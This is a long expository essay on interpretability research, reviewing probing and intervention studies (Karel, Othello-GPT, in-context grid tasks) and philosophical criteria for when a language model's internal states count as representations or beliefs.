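One possible explanation is that the model sees the output grids before it writes the program, and they show where the robot ends up under the original rules. Its internal states can contain that information whether or not it has worked out the steps in between. A probe that combined a record of the operations with information about the final position would do better on the original rules than on the flipped ones. The same problem affects the first version's finding that a probe could predict the robot's direction one or two operations ahead. The programs the model wrote in that version averaged only about 1.6 operations, so a state one or two steps ahead must often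 have been the final one, which the model had already seen.

A second possibility is that the adversarial semantics are harder. Only two of the five operations change the robot's direction under Karel's real rules, but four do under the adversarial rules, so any probe on any model has more to track.

In an appendix to the published study, Jin and Rinard had already reported a version of the experiment in which they replaced every output grid with an empty one and fed the model the original program instead of letting it write its own. Because the model could no longer choose the next operation, the fairest comparison is the state after the last operation it had read. In that comparison, the flip gaps shrank to 0.7 points for the linear probe, 0.3 for the probe with one hidden layer and 0.1 for the probe with two. The adversarial gaps stayed between 4.8 and 15.1 points, but they have the problem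 just described. The model had also never seen empty outputs in training, so this change may have impaired some of its ability as well as removing the clues.

The linear result is hard to explain if the model stored the robot's current direction in a form that a linear probe could read, because the flipped direction should then have been clearly harder to extract. In one breakdown by length, the difference for direction did grow, from about −0.5 points after one operation to 3.1 after five. This modest effect is roughly what one would expect if the model tracked direction a little and the two sets of rules could diverge more in longer programs.

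### A fairer set of altered rules

*Latent Causal Probing* contains the most convincing evidence. Jin and Rinard used randomly generated programs and replaced each output grid with a copy of the input, so the output revealed nothing about what the program did. Their new rules swap only the effects of the two turns and the forward move: `turnRight` turns the robot left, `turnLeft` moves it forward, and `move` turns it right. The marker operations still don't change its position or direction. The altered language therefore has as many turns and moves as the original, but the resulting routes aren't just mirror images.

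With these rules, the gaps were about 12 points for the probe with one hidden layer and 15 for the probe with two, at program lengths whose outcomes the model had seen in training. At lengths it hadn't seen, they were about 4 and 7 points. Swapping only `move` and `turnLeft` gave almost the same results. But when the researchers swapped only the two turns, as in the flip semantics, the gaps were essentially noise around zero. They attribute this to the mirrored routes being similar, and argue that a single positive result from a fair control is enough.

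The argument is reasonable, and the result counts against the idea that the model keeps only a record. If it did, all of these languages should have been equally easy to read from its internal states. It is less clear how much the model computes. A gap shows that training left something in the internal states that favours the real rules. This might be a complete, current picture of the robot or a few partial results, such as how far it has travelled. *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language* (Jin, 2024) describes the findings as strong evidence that language models can learn latent concepts, the unseen states that explain how a text came about. The controlled gaps support this claim for some information about those states, but the original 82.3% shouldn't be taken as a measure of how much.

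The method also requires a language whose rules a researcher can change. Nobody knows what English text would look like if "dog" were an adverb, an example from *Latent Causal Probing*. For most of what interests people about large language models, researchers have no flip semantics to compare with.

### Meaning as behaviour and meaning as reference

Even a perfect score would have shown only that the model had acquired the formal semantics of Karel, which is the standard sense of "meaning" for programs. Formal semantics defines how one arrangement of symbols leads to another, and it doesn't require a robot to exist. The robot in these experiments is an arrow character in a grid of characters. If someone used the same text to describe a cursor on a screen, every operation would keep its formal semantics, but the programs would be about something else.

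When people ask whether a model knows what "cat" means, they usually want to know whether anything in it refers to cats. The Karel study can't answer that kind of question because it never connects the symbols with anything outside the text. Whether text alone could make such a connection is a separate dispute, and the first version of the study took a side by claiming that "meaning is learnable from form". The experiments can test that claim if "meaning" is limited to formal semantics, but the critics the study was answering, including Bender and Koller, used the word more broadly.

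The paper's title narrowed over time. Besides *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs*, it had 2023 workshop versions titled *Meaning in Language Models* and *Can Chatbots "Understand"?*. The 2024 conference programme listed it as *Emerging Representations of Formal Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, and it then appeared as *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics*. The claim in the abstract also changed, from learning "meaning" to learning to represent "the formal semantics of programs". The experiments changed as well. The first version probed only for direction, with a linear probe, and its only control was the adversarial rules. The later title is more accurate, although the published paper still lists "Emergence of meaning" among its contributions.

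MIT News, by contrast, reported that the model had developed its "own understanding of reality". In the same article, Rinard says the experiments "are not designed to answer" whether the model uses its internal picture of the robot to solve the task, which remains an open question. The headline doesn't mention this limit. Jin and Rinard changed the labels and retrained the probe, but unlike the Othello researchers, they never edited an internal state to see whether the model would write a different program. They therefore showed that information about the robot can be decoded from the model's internal states, but not whether that information guides the model's choice of operations or is a by-product.

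### Tests on larger models

Jin and Rinard's own follow-up is the closest thing to a replication of the Karel study. Other researchers have studied related questions in much larger models, with mixed results.

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 leading models short programs in a simplified version of C, along with a full set of formal rules for running them, and asked for the final values of the variables. In some tests the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` meant subtraction. The best accuracy was around 90% under normal rules, but it fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when the rules changed or the programs became more complex. Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that the models often rely on what they have already learned to associate with the symbols.

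This test measures behaviour, so it doesn't settle what the models represent. A model might fail it because its internal states faithfully track ordinary addition, just as the Karel model's states should be a poor guide to a robot that turns the wrong way. The result does show that learning one formal semantics, in whatever way, is different from being able to follow whatever semantics someone writes down.

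Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, edited models' internal states. They asked models to write a function in a particular programming language. After the models had processed the request, they blocked access to the function's description, so the models had to rely on what they had stored at later positions in the prompt. To change the function, they used requests in other programming languages to compute the average difference between the stored states for two functions, such as adding a number's digits and multiplying them. They then added this difference to the stored state for a request in the target language. After this edit, three large models and a recurrent network often wrote code for the new function that passed six unit tests. The same edits failed on Pythia-6.9b, an older model with little training on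 code.

These edits show that the models use the stored states, which the Karel study couldn't show for the states it found. However, the researchers chose models that were good at storing requests and only four programming tasks, all of which those models could already do from memory. The stored states also differ from the Karel ones in that they represent which function the model should write, whatever language it writes in, and not the values a program would pass through as it runs.

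Christensen and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial data in which several "languages" shared the same functions. One could look back only eight tokens at a time, and combined edits to its function and language worked in 99% of trials. Another, which could look back over the whole text, predicted the next token equally well, but the same edits worked in only 9% of trials. Blocking its access to the description left little usable information at the later positions. A model that can always look back at the text has less need to store what it has worked out. So without the probes and the altered rules, the 92.4% of programs that Jin and Rinard's model got right couldn't have shown that it kept track of the robot.

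## When does an internal state count as a representation?

Decoding the robot's position from Jin and Rinard's model does not by itself show whether the model used that information. Whether the decoded states are representations depends on the requirements for being one. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns three requirements that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept into tests that researchers can approximate with probes and interventions. The most disputed requirement, and the hardest to test, is that a representation must be able to be wrong. It may also be the only one that distinguishes a representation from an ordinary link in a causal chain.

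### Harding's three criteria

Harding splits a model in two at one layer. The earlier layers turn an input s into an internal state h(s), and the later layers turn h(s) into an output. She also fixes a task D, which is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. Let Z be a property of the inputs, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The model's states across the whole task, h(D), represent Z if they meet three criteria:

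1. **Information:** h(D) carries information about Z.
2. **Use:** the model uses that information to perform D.
3. **Misrepresentation:** a state h(s) could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input s in D.

She offers these as building blocks for a theory, because philosophers who accept all three still disagree about the details.

A probe tests the first criterion. The information that the states carry about Z is

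I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z in bits, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the state. A probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than H(Z | h), so a good probe guarantees a minimum amount of information. If half the subjects are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average error of 0.2 bits on new sentences shows that the states carry at least 0.8 bits about number.

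For the second criterion, a researcher edits the state to remove the information and checks whether the output suffers. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers read number from the state. An edit might fool one probe and leave the information in some other form that the later layers still use. Harding therefore asks for an edit, a, that makes every successful and plausible probe g less certain,

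H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

while the probes for any other property Y give almost the same answers as before:

D_KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A probe is plausible if it can reasonably stand in for the later layers, for example because it is linear and no larger than necessary. If the output then gets worse in a way that losing information about Z would explain, the model was using that information.

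### Testing for singular and plural

One of Harding's examples is BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. In "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT assigns a higher probability to "waves" than to "wave". The hypothesis is that it does so because its states represent the man as singular.

A researcher would first train several probes to predict grammatical number from BERT's internal state. Suppose they give "singular" a probability of 99% for this sentence. She then edits the state until they give "singular" and "plural" 50% each. If the later layers were using this information, BERT should now assign "waves" and "wave" about equal probabilities.

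A worse output isn't enough by itself to show that an internal state represents a particular property. Harding credits an anonymous referee with a similar case, in which a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If the model lost information about number, one would expect a shift to 50% each. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" is no evidence about number, even if it makes the predictions worse, because the model still prefers a singular verb.

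Even the shift to 50% could be misleading, because BERT also needs the information that the verb goes with "man" and not with "children". If the edit destroyed that information, the two verb forms might become equally likely even though the model still represented each noun's number correctly. So the researcher also has to train probes for sentence structure and check that the edit hasn't changed their outputs. Baldwin ran into the same problem with Othello, where an edit to A1 also changed B2.

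Researchers can't check every other property, so Harding suggests checking those that feature in a plausible rival explanation and comparing the edit with random edits of the same size. Existing methods fall short of her test in different ways. One repeatedly trains linear probes and deletes the directions they find, which can damage other properties that share those directions and leave nonlinear information behind. Step-by-step edits like Li and colleagues' often rely on a single probe for the property, though Harding notes that a researcher could add a penalty for disturbing other probes. In a third method, researchers copy in the state from a different sentence and have to assume that the model represented that sentence correctly. Harding treats her tests as ideals, so an experiment can support a claim about representation more or less strongly.

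### Decodable, used, and still only a relay

Many probing studies test only the first criterion. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe is scored without reference to the task the model was trained on, so even a high score does not show whether the model's predictions depend on the property.

A property can be decodable even when it is useless for the task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which every example had the same value for some property, so the property couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' states. However, Belinkov cites a study by Lovering and colleagues in which models tended to rely on the properties that were easiest to extract. Decodability is therefore some evidence of use, but not enough to establish it.

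Evidence that a model uses an internal state may still not be enough to show that the state is a representation. The philosopher William Ramsey has complained that machine-learning researchers count any causal step between input and output as a representation. *Representation in large language models* quotes him as saying that this turns the theory that minds work by representing into a theory of whatever is "causally relevant to the processing". In his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, he asked what job a state has to do to count as a representation, and argued that most of the supposed representations in cognitive science don't do it. His "job description challenge" is to show that calling a state a representation explains something that calling it a reliable causal relay would not.

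A doorbell wire, like the sagging gutter in the earlier example, carries information that has downstream effects. It passes a rough version of Harding's first two tests, since cutting it stops the bell from working, as expected. But an electrician can explain everything the wire does without mentioning what it represents.

### Yetman's account

*Representation in large language models* is by Cameron Yetman, who meets the challenge by pointing to flexible behaviour. On Yetman's account, an internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if all of the following are true:

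- R carries information about z.
- S can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour by S in relation to z.
- R plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

He claims that the four conditions are jointly sufficient and leaves open whether each is necessary. His running example is a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets, and a driver who navigates by it exploits that information, whereas someone who uses it to mop up milk does not. The map also carries information about which ink the printing works had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because the driver does nothing that relates to ink.

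Behaviour is robust if it persists through small changes in circumstances. Yetman borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel can reach a bird feeder under many different conditions. A neuron-by-neuron explanation would differ each time, but the claim that the squirrel represents the feeder's location covers every case. Treating the doorbell wire as a representation adds no such generality, because a description of the circuit already covers every press of the button.

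Yetman contrasts representation with a look-up table, which can only return the answers stored in it. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, has no answer for 13 × 12. Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, all from one part of the spectrum, then asked it about codes from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. The figure was 36% when they rotated the whole colour scheme, so that every pair was new but the colours kept their relations to each other, and 13% when they scrambled the pairs randomly. A representation of how colours relate to each other can explain the result for the rotated scheme, which is hard to explain by memorised pairs.

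A sceptic could reply that the model has a fuzzier kind of table, which gives a new input the answer stored for similar ones. Yetman responds that the groupings in such a table would themselves be representations. He gives the example of a translator that sorts words by their pairs of adjacent letters, and translates the unfamiliar word "kitty" as *chaton* because it shares more letter pairs with "kitten" than with "cat". If that is enough for representation, the standard is low, and Ramsey could reasonably ask what calling the groupings representations adds to a description of the sorting.

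### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

Harding begins the case for the third criterion by observing that people study language models largely to understand the models' failures, and presumably to correct them. If "the model represents the subject as plural" explains why a model chose the right verb, then "the model represents the subject as plural when it is singular" should explain some of its wrong choices.

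Yetman leaves this criterion out because he thinks that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success and failure by themselves. A driver with a perfect map will reliably get lost if she always holds it the wrong way round, while a driver whose map shows only the highways correctly will do well as long as she stays on them. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state that can't be false.

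The highway map is wrong about the side streets even if the driver never finds out. The example shows that an error need not cause a failure, which is a problem for Harding's test, which checks whether the output improves once the error is removed. But it doesn't show that something could be a map without being able to be wrong, and Harding's criterion requires only that error be possible. She also accepts that errors don't always make the output worse. The point about knowledge doesn't show this either. Nobody can know something false, but the state that amounts to knowledge today could have been a false belief if the facts had been different.

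Another reason to keep the criterion, which neither of them gives in quite this form, is that the capacity for error is the clearest difference between a representation and a relay. A doorbell that rings because its wiring is damp is faulty but, like the gutter, it isn't mistaken. An account that drops the criterion therefore has to meet Ramsey's challenge some other way. Yetman's appeal to robust behaviour does so only in part, as his translator example shows.

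### Why correlation can't reveal an error

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue, argues that most interpretability methods do not allow for a state to be wrong. Suppose a state is active when a model encounters a horse, and occasionally when it encounters a cow at night. Intuitively, the model has mistaken the cow for a horse. But a method that infers the state's content from its correlations runs into the disjunction problem again, because it will assign the content "horse, or cow at night", which makes the state right about the cow.

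John adds that a researcher who looks for a state that is active if and only if horses are involved will pass over the real horse state, because that state is sometimes wrong. Or she may find it and mistake its errors for additional, unrelated meanings.

The argument works well against labels that researchers write after reading the passages on which a feature is most active. It is weaker against a probe, because the researcher chooses the labels independently and can say when the state doesn't match them. But the standard of correctness then comes from the researcher. Steve compares this to a false sentence in Wikipedia, which is an error only because of how people read it. He says a language model that predicts the next token well isn't getting anything wrong by its own standard. The two speakers look for a standard that doesn't depend on the researcher in what training selected a state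 to do. This follows one of the main theories of content, on which a state's meaning is fixed by what it was selected to do.

### An experiment that could show an error

Harding's third test is an edit that corrects the state. If p is the true label, the edit has to move every plausible probe towards it,

D_KL(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D_KL(p ‖ g(h))

and again leave other properties alone. In her invented example, BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. Suppose the probes give "noun" a probability of 10%, a divergence of 3.3 bits from the truth, and an edit raises this to 90%, a divergence of 0.15 bits. If BERT then finds the sentence more likely to be grammatical, the original state misrepresented "waltzes".

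Othello would be a good place to try this, because the true board is known and Li and colleagues' network trained on championship games made enough illegal predictions to provide plenty of failures to examine. A researcher would look for illegal predictions where several probes agree on the wrong state for a square, and where the move would have been legal if the probes had been right. She would then correct only that square in the network's activations. If the network stops predicting the illegal move, and equally large edits elsewhere don't have the same effect, the network had misrepresented the square.

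One reader warned in a comment on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* that when a "cat" feature is active for a raccoon, the mistake may lie in the method that found the feature rather than in the model. This is a serious worry for the championship network, because the probes often misread its board. The network's moves help separate these cases. If the moves fit the board that the probes read, the error is probably in the network, and if they fit the true board, the error is in the probes.

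Another comment on the dialogue suggests using an observer's later predictions to decide whether her state means "horse" or "horse, or cow at night". If she confidently expects to see a horse when she shines a torch on the cow, she mistook the cow for a horse. If she gives even odds to a horse's brown coat and a cow's patches, perhaps her state did mean "horse, or cow at night". The same test could answer someone who insists that the state for D5 means "mine, or yours in the positions where this happens". In Othello, a disc affects which moves are legal along several lines at once. If the network's predictions are wrong along all of those lines, but would be right if the disc belonged to the player to move, then "mine" describes the state better than the disjunction does.

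This kind of experiment first requires many positions in which the state for D5 is right and the network uses it. Otherwise, a researcher would have no reason to think that the state is about D5, or to call a mismatch a failure to represent D5 correctly.

### Four standards for belief

A belief has to meet more requirements than a representation of grammatical number, because it has to represent something as true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for judging whether an internal state marks sentences as true or false in the way a belief does. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. The table shows what each standard excludes and gives an example of what could still pass if a researcher relied on that standard alone.

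| Standard | What it requires | What it rules out | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer | A state unrelated to truth | "True and easy to verify online" |
| Coherence | The readings agree across negations, combinations and paraphrases | A state that follows the wording | "Believed by most Westerners" |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works for every subject | Separate codes for cities and for numbers | The length of the sentence |
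| Use | The model's output depends on the state as it would on a belief | Inert decodable information | "The answer to give here is yes" |

Herrmann and Levinstein support the first two rows with their own earlier experiments. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes for truth on sentences without negations, such as "Penguins can fly". The probes were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had also trained on some other negated sentences. This shows that the probes had not learned to detect truth.

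A researcher can check a model's coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't believe both that it is and that it isn't. Burns and colleagues built a method on this idea, but it also proved fragile when sentences contained negations. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that this is because too many things besides belief are coherent. For example, what most Westerners believe is about as consistent as what is true.

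They defend uniformity on practical grounds. If a model tracked truth differently for each subject, it would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't use what they learned about cities to find out what it believes about medicine. They also acknowledge some weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the direction for truth sometimes differed even between positive and negated statements about cities.

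Whether a model uses a representation is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. If a researcher changes the state for "People" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are". Changing a belief has no fixed effect, because an honest speaker and a liar with the same belief would say different things. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking at decisions. Suppose a model is advising someone who is about to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If an edit makes the model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model should recommend the newspaper. This is a better test than asking the model whether the sentence is true, because a state that only determined the model's answer to that question would pass the second test.

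Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for their purposes, because a state that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. That is right once a researcher has established that the state is about truth. If the state is instead about what most Westerners believe, marking a popular falsehood as true is not an error. Researchers therefore first have to use the four standards (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) to determine what the state is about. Accuracy is especially important here, because it requires the state to be right about easy facts before anyone treats its other readings as mistakes.

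### Do accounts of representation assume what they explain?

All of these tests apply to a finished model. In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) argues that the main theories in philosophy of mind can't explain how a system that represents nothing could come to represent something. Wu is concerned with states that stand for something, that the system uses in a way that is sensitive to what they stand for, and that can be wrong.

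The argument is a regress. A theory of how a system acquired its first representation has to start from some fact about the system, but Wu says existing theories start from facts about systems that already represent. Jerry Fodor's theory that thinking is computation in an inner language starts from mental symbols. Theories that derive content from natural selection start from mechanisms whose states already guide behaviour. Each theory then has to explain how the system acquired those symbols or mechanisms, and faces the same problem again. Wu concludes that an adequate theory must describe the system before it had representations without using any concept that presupposes representation, and must make the change intelligible in the same terms.

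Wu argues that some stopping points for explanation are worse than others, in reply to the objection that every explanation has to stop somewhere. Classical geneticists could use genes to explain heredity without knowing what genes were made of, but nobody can explain the first replicator by appealing to genetic replication.

The weak step in the argument is the claim that guiding behaviour already counts as representation. Before training, Li and colleagues' network had no board state that researchers could read, but after training it had one they could edit. Training made a long series of small adjustments to the network's weights, all of which can be described without mentioning what anything represents. Harding's first two criteria don't mention it either, so a researcher could use them to work out roughly when the network began to carry and use information about the board. Wu's own comparison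 with the first replicator supports the same point, since a chemist could explain that replicator by starting from molecules that copied themselves slightly and badly.

Wu replies that a physical history explains how certain states arose but not why they count as representations. That is true, but it changes the question from how representations begin to what a representation is. If a theory can explain what a representation is without circularity, then representations begin when a system first meets the theory's conditions. Wu examines five traditions and invites counterexamples, but this does not show that every possible answer is circular.

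Wu also uses large language models as an example of a system that has sophisticated statistics but may have no representations. The supporting studies, from 2023 and 2024, found that models failed when familiar wording didn't match the logical structure. Those models are now several generations old. A model could also fail such a test because it has a representation but uses it poorly, and Wu accepts that the evidence doesn't settle whether large language models have representations.

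The complaint does apply to some definitions. Yetman says that a system exploits the information in R when its behaviour can depend on R in a "content-relevant way", which assumes that R has a content. He could avoid this by saying how the behaviour should change with the streets, without mentioning content.

Wu's standard of correctness also requires that an error count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only in the eyes of an observer. Harding's test doesn't meet this requirement, because the researcher chooses both the task and the labels. The gap between the test and the requirement seems small for Othello-GPT, because training penalised bad predictions and a network whose internal board state is wrong will tend to make them. The gap is wider for a large language model, because its training text contains falsehoods, and a state that is wrong about cats can be what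 the model needs to predict a false statement about them.

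## Do models use the representations they form?

Harding's second criterion for a representation is that the model uses the information in it. Othello-GPT met this criterion, because editing its internal representation of the board changed its moves, but it had learned to represent the board over millions of training games. A chatbot also has to handle structures that first appear in a prompt, such as the layout of an unfamiliar program. Its internal states can come to mirror such a structure within a single prompt, without any change to its weights. It is less clear whether the model can then use those states to answer questions about the structure.

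### Ordinary words on a hidden grid

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, including "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4-by-4 grid. They took a random walk between neighbouring squares, wrote down the word on each one, and gave the list to Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt contained no other information about the grid. The model had to continue the list, and its score was the total probability it gave to the last word's neighbours on the grid.

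The researchers averaged each word's recent internal states and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they differed most. With a long enough list, the plot looked like the grid. But the words' ordinary meanings sometimes had a larger effect than the new arrangement. When the researchers put the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the first two directions still showed their usual order, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth.

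Dirichlet energy measures how well the states match the grid. It adds up the squared distances between the states of neighbouring words, so a low value means that neighbours have similar states. Researchers usually divide it by the same sum over all pairs of words, so that shrinking every state equally makes no difference:

E = Σ(neighbours) ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ(all pairs) ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

A second measure, distance correlation, is the correlation between how far apart two words' states are and how many steps apart the words are on the grid.

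Suppose four words are arranged in a line, apple – car – bird – water, and each state is a single number instead of a list of thousands. Initially, the numbers form a scale from living things to machines.

| | apple | car | bird | water | Dirichlet energy | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the walk | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 14/20 = 0.70 | −0.2 |
| After the walk | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3/20 = 0.15 | 1.0 |

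Before the walk, the three pairs of neighbours differ by 3, 2 and 1, and the squares of these differences add up to 14. After the walk, each pair differs by 1.

In Llama, the energy reached its lowest point shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the rearranged states allow the model to do the task. They also edited the last word's state to match another word's along the two main directions. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without an edit. Editing three directions raised this to 68%. They describe the causal relationship as strong but incomplete.

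### A map or a list of pairs?

A model can continue a walk without a map. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the list, "bird" is a legal continuation the next time "apple" appears, because consecutive words are always neighbours. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that Llama mostly chooses words this way. Language models have a well-known mechanism for this, built from two kinds of attention head (a component that copies information from earlier positions). Previous-token heads record at each position which word came just before, and induction heads use these records to find what followed the current word last time.

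When Arditi switched off the 32 strongest induction heads, accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.40. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced it to 0.30, while switching off 32 other heads chosen at random made little difference. Without the induction heads, the grid was still visible in the plot, so having grid-shaped states isn't enough to do the task.

Previous-token heads may also explain where the grid comes from. They mix each word's state with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour on the grid, so the average state for "car" contains a little of "apple" and "bird". Arditi gave 16 words random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. This single step produced a clear grid in the plot. Arditi acknowledges that this doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear in the real model, but it does mean that states can mirror a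 structure as a side effect of something simpler.

The grid is probably more than a side effect, though. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, a replication by jackransome on a personal blog, reports that removing three directions that carried the grid lowered accuracy from 89% to 70%, while removing three random directions had no effect. This fits Park and colleagues' own edits, but neither experiment shows that the model uses the grid as a map. An edit that makes "apple" resemble "water" might just cause the induction heads to look up what followed "water". To test whether the model has a usable map, researchers have to ask it something that the list of pairs doesn't answer directly.

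### Inert and deployable representations

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, February 2026) defines a representation as deployable for a particular context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context, and inert if it doesn't, even if a researcher can decode it. The same representation can therefore be deployable in one context and inert in another. A representation is flexibly deployable if the model can also use it in contexts other than the one that produced it.

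The experiments used four open models: Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The hidden structures were 4-by-4 and 5-by-5 grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. All four models' internal states came to match these structures, although in some cases the match later got worse.

The first test only delayed the prediction. In one version, the walk was at the start of the model's reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, so a few formatting tokens separated its last word from the model's answer. The models reliably gave a legal next word in the first version but struggled in the second. Their internal states during the walk matched the grid about equally well in both, so the delay hadn't produced a worse grid. Arditi's account would predict this failure, because the induction heads look up what followed the current token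 earlier, and after a delay the current token is no longer "apple".

The second test, adaptive world modeling, requires a model to apply a new rule to the structure. After the walk, the prompt gives pairs of words that follow a rule such as "two steps down", and then a new word for the model to pair. On the four-word line, the prompt might pair "apple" with "bird" and then give "car", and the correct answer would be "water". "Car" and "water" are never next to each other in the walk, so the model has to combine two steps.

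The open models did badly, with best scores of about 40% on the 4-by-4 grid for both one-step and two-step rules. With a one-step rule, a model can score 33.3% on that grid (and 31.2% on the 5-by-5 grid) by naming any neighbour it saw in the walk, so 40% is only slightly better than guessing.

That method never works for a two-step rule, but a model could still be right a third of the time by merely avoiding the words already used in the examples, which makes 40% less impressive. The 4-by-4 grid has only eight pairs of words two steps apart vertically, and they use each of the 16 words once. The prompt showed six of these pairs and one word of a seventh, so such a model would have three words left to choose from.

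The models could learn the task's rules. When Lepori and colleagues listed each word with its coordinates, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models scored above 75% on the 4-by-4 grid. So the difficulty was in turning the walk into a usable grid. Longer walks didn't help, and neither did showing the model completed versions of the task with the same words in the same places.

Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert. But when the same words appeared again in the examples, their states matched the grid less well than they had during the walk, so the model may have lacked a good grid when it needed one, rather than having one and failing to use it. The researchers also inferred that the grid was inert from wrong answers, without editing it to see whether the answers changed.

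An edit that leaves a model's behaviour unchanged does not settle whether the model uses the representation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as an agent moving towards a goal on a grid. The researchers replaced some of its internal states with states from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them at one layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts, while replacing them at every layer always did. The single-layer result could easily have been mistaken for proof that the model did not use those states. But the all-layer result does not prove that it did, because replacing the states for the grid at every layer is nearly the same as giving the model a different grid.

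### Reasoning models

Lepori and colleagues also gave the task to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, four leading models from 2025. These models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they could in principle work out the grid in that reasoning. They did much better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

The researchers examined the two Gemini models further and found that they made almost no mistakes when the prompt described the grid outright. The models were less reliable at recognising that a walk came from a grid, even when the grader accepted any mention of a grid of the right size. Telling them the grid's size and that the examples moved from one position to another improved their accuracy but did not make it perfect.

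These results are weaker evidence about internal representations than the ones for open models, because outsiders can't inspect the internal states of Gemini or GPT-5. A reasoning model may solve the task by using a grid it has written down, or fail because it wrote the grid incorrectly. In some tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with its written reasoning switched off. Lepori and colleagues speculate that this forced it to rely on its internal states, which may have been more accurate than what it wrote. Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did worse when they cut its reasoning to the minimum. All four models have since been superseded, so their scores don't show what current systems can do.

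### Worked examples from other grids

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (September 2026) found that models do much better on this task when they see worked examples before the real question. They gave the model up to 32 examples, each with its own walk, its own pairs of words two steps apart, and the answer. The words were all fruits, in a new arrangement each time, so the model could not copy an answer from one example to the next. Accuracy rose for all three sizes of Qwen3 they tested in detail (4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and on all five kinds of grid. It rose even when the examples came from a differently shaped grid.

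The worked examples moved the model's representation of the grid without improving it. Dirichlet energy stayed about the same however many examples the prompt contained, and so did the score of a linear probe trained to tell which fruits were neighbours. But a probe trained on states from prompts with worked examples failed on prompts without them, because the examples had moved the information to nearly perpendicular directions. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the later computation can read the grid more easily from the new directions.

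To test whether the model used the grid, they removed it from the states of the words in the walk,

h′ = h − P(h − h̄)

where h̄ is the average state over all the words and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the probe's directions. They retrained the probe and repeated the removal several times, since one pass might leave some of the grid behind. Compared with removing random directions, removing the grid did more damage when the prompt contained worked examples than when it didn't.

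This is good evidence that a model can go from mostly not using a kind of representation to being able to use it, without the representation becoming more accurate. But a model that does badly without worked examples has less accuracy to lose, and the comparison with random directions may not fully correct for that. The researchers also note that they did not compare the grid with other information relevant to the task. Some of the improvement in accuracy may come from eliminating candidates, a possibility they examine separately.

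*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) also reports that models use relations they pick up from a prompt. Models with more than about ten billion parameters inferred relationships that the prompt had not stated. The information was in a small set of the key-value pairs that attention stores for later positions to look up. Altering these pairs gave the models "false memories", which changed their answers in predictable ways. The models mostly stored links between pairs of things and combined them when a question required it, instead of placing everything in one system of coordinates, as a map would.

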